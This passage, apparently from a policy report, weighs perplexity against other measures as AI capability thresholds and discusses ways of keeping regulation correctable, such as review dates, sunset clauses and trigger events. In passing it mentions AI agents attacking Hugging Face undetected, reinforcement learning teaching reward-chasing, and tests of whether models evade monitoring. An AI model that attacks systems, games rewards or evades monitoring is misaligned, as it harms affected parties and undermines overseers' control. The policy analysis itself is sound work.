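On OpenAI's main test data, drawn from its own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). At about 0.76, a model began to solve open mathematics problems. Pachocki expects further major abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can monitor AI well enough. But the proposal does not precisely define "well enough" or specify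 how to measure it or who would check, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

Perplexity has the clear advantage over computing power that it falls when a developer finds a more efficient way to train, but it is harder to compare across companies. Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft could report a loss of 0.819 for one of its models on OpenAI's scale only because it had OpenAI's test data and divides text into tokens in the same way. He also pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although nearly three years separated them.

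Anthropic's main objection explains that last result. Loss describes a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss "does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning". Developers can therefore make a model far more capable without changing its loss. In *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), the Chinese news site IT之家 reported the scores Kaplan used for comparison, including results on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests.

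| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | AECI score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Radar Digital noted that the AECI scores come from tests with different set-ups, so small gaps mean little. But the 12-point gap between these two models is large on this scale. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with almost the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140.

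Kaplan also warned that developers could game a limit on loss, or get around it by relying more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase rewards in ways nobody intended. He would combine tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, records of how much AI speeds up research, outside assessors working inside the company, and a delay before staff use a new model to build its successor. This combination describes danger better than any one number, but it is harder to write into law because people can disagree about each part more easily than about whether a training run exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

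A legislature can choose a measure to suit each rule. Reporting duties could cover every model from any company that spends more than a set amount on AI development, since including too many models does little harm. Only tests of the finished model, judged by people who can explain their decision, are good enough to justify blocking a release.

### Keeping a rule correctable

Some of these choices will turn out to be wrong, and legislators can make the mistakes cheaper to fix when they draft the law.

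Legislatures can write their findings into the law, with a date and a source for each. A reporting law might state that in July 2026 OpenAI did not know its agents had attacked Hugging Face until after Hugging Face detected them. Later legislators can then check whether companies have become better at noticing. However, a company may argue in court that a finding is out of date and that the duty based on it should no longer apply. The law should therefore state that its duties stay in force until the legislature changes them.

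A law can let officials adjust its thresholds without new legislation. The European Commission, for example, can amend the EU's compute threshold itself. SB 53 is more cautious. California's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the law's definitions each year from 2027, but the Legislature will decide whether to make them. The European method is faster but gives more power to officials, and lobbyists will target them because their decisions get less public scrutiny. Companies also have to plan training runs without knowing which rules will apply. Legislators can limit both problems by setting a range within which officials may move the threshold and requiring them to publish their reasons.

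A review date requires someone to look at the law again. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow tenfold between yearly reviews, so a review every five years would be close to useless for any rule that depends on AI capabilities. Reviews take staff time, and a legislature can ignore them. Requiring a committee hearing on each review would make it a little harder to ignore.

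A sunset clause ends the rule on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. In the break-even example, timely repeal cut the rule's cost from 10 units to 2, so members can accept weaker evidence if they trust the clause to work. But opponents then only have to block renewal, and a divided legislature may lose a rule when the danger is greatest. Companies may also put off expensive compliance, hoping the law will lapse. Sunset clauses suit prohibitions better than reporting duties, because a gap in the reports would make it harder to see whether incidents had become more common.

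Legislators can also name events that force an early reassessment. For a law like SB 53, these might include:

- a model below the threshold matches the test scores of one above it
- a second developer reports the same kind of containment failure
- an evaluator tells the legislature that a developer has refused access

The first of these would have prompted California to review its compute threshold as soon as a smaller Claude model matched a larger one. But somebody has to collect the scores, developers will lobby over which events to include, and false alarms will waste some hearings. An event should therefore start a review with a deadline, perhaps 60 days, and leave the rule unchanged until members have voted. Perplexity would be useful here despite its faults, because a loss below 0.70, though weak grounds for stopping a model, would be a good reason to ask OpenAI what the model can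 do.
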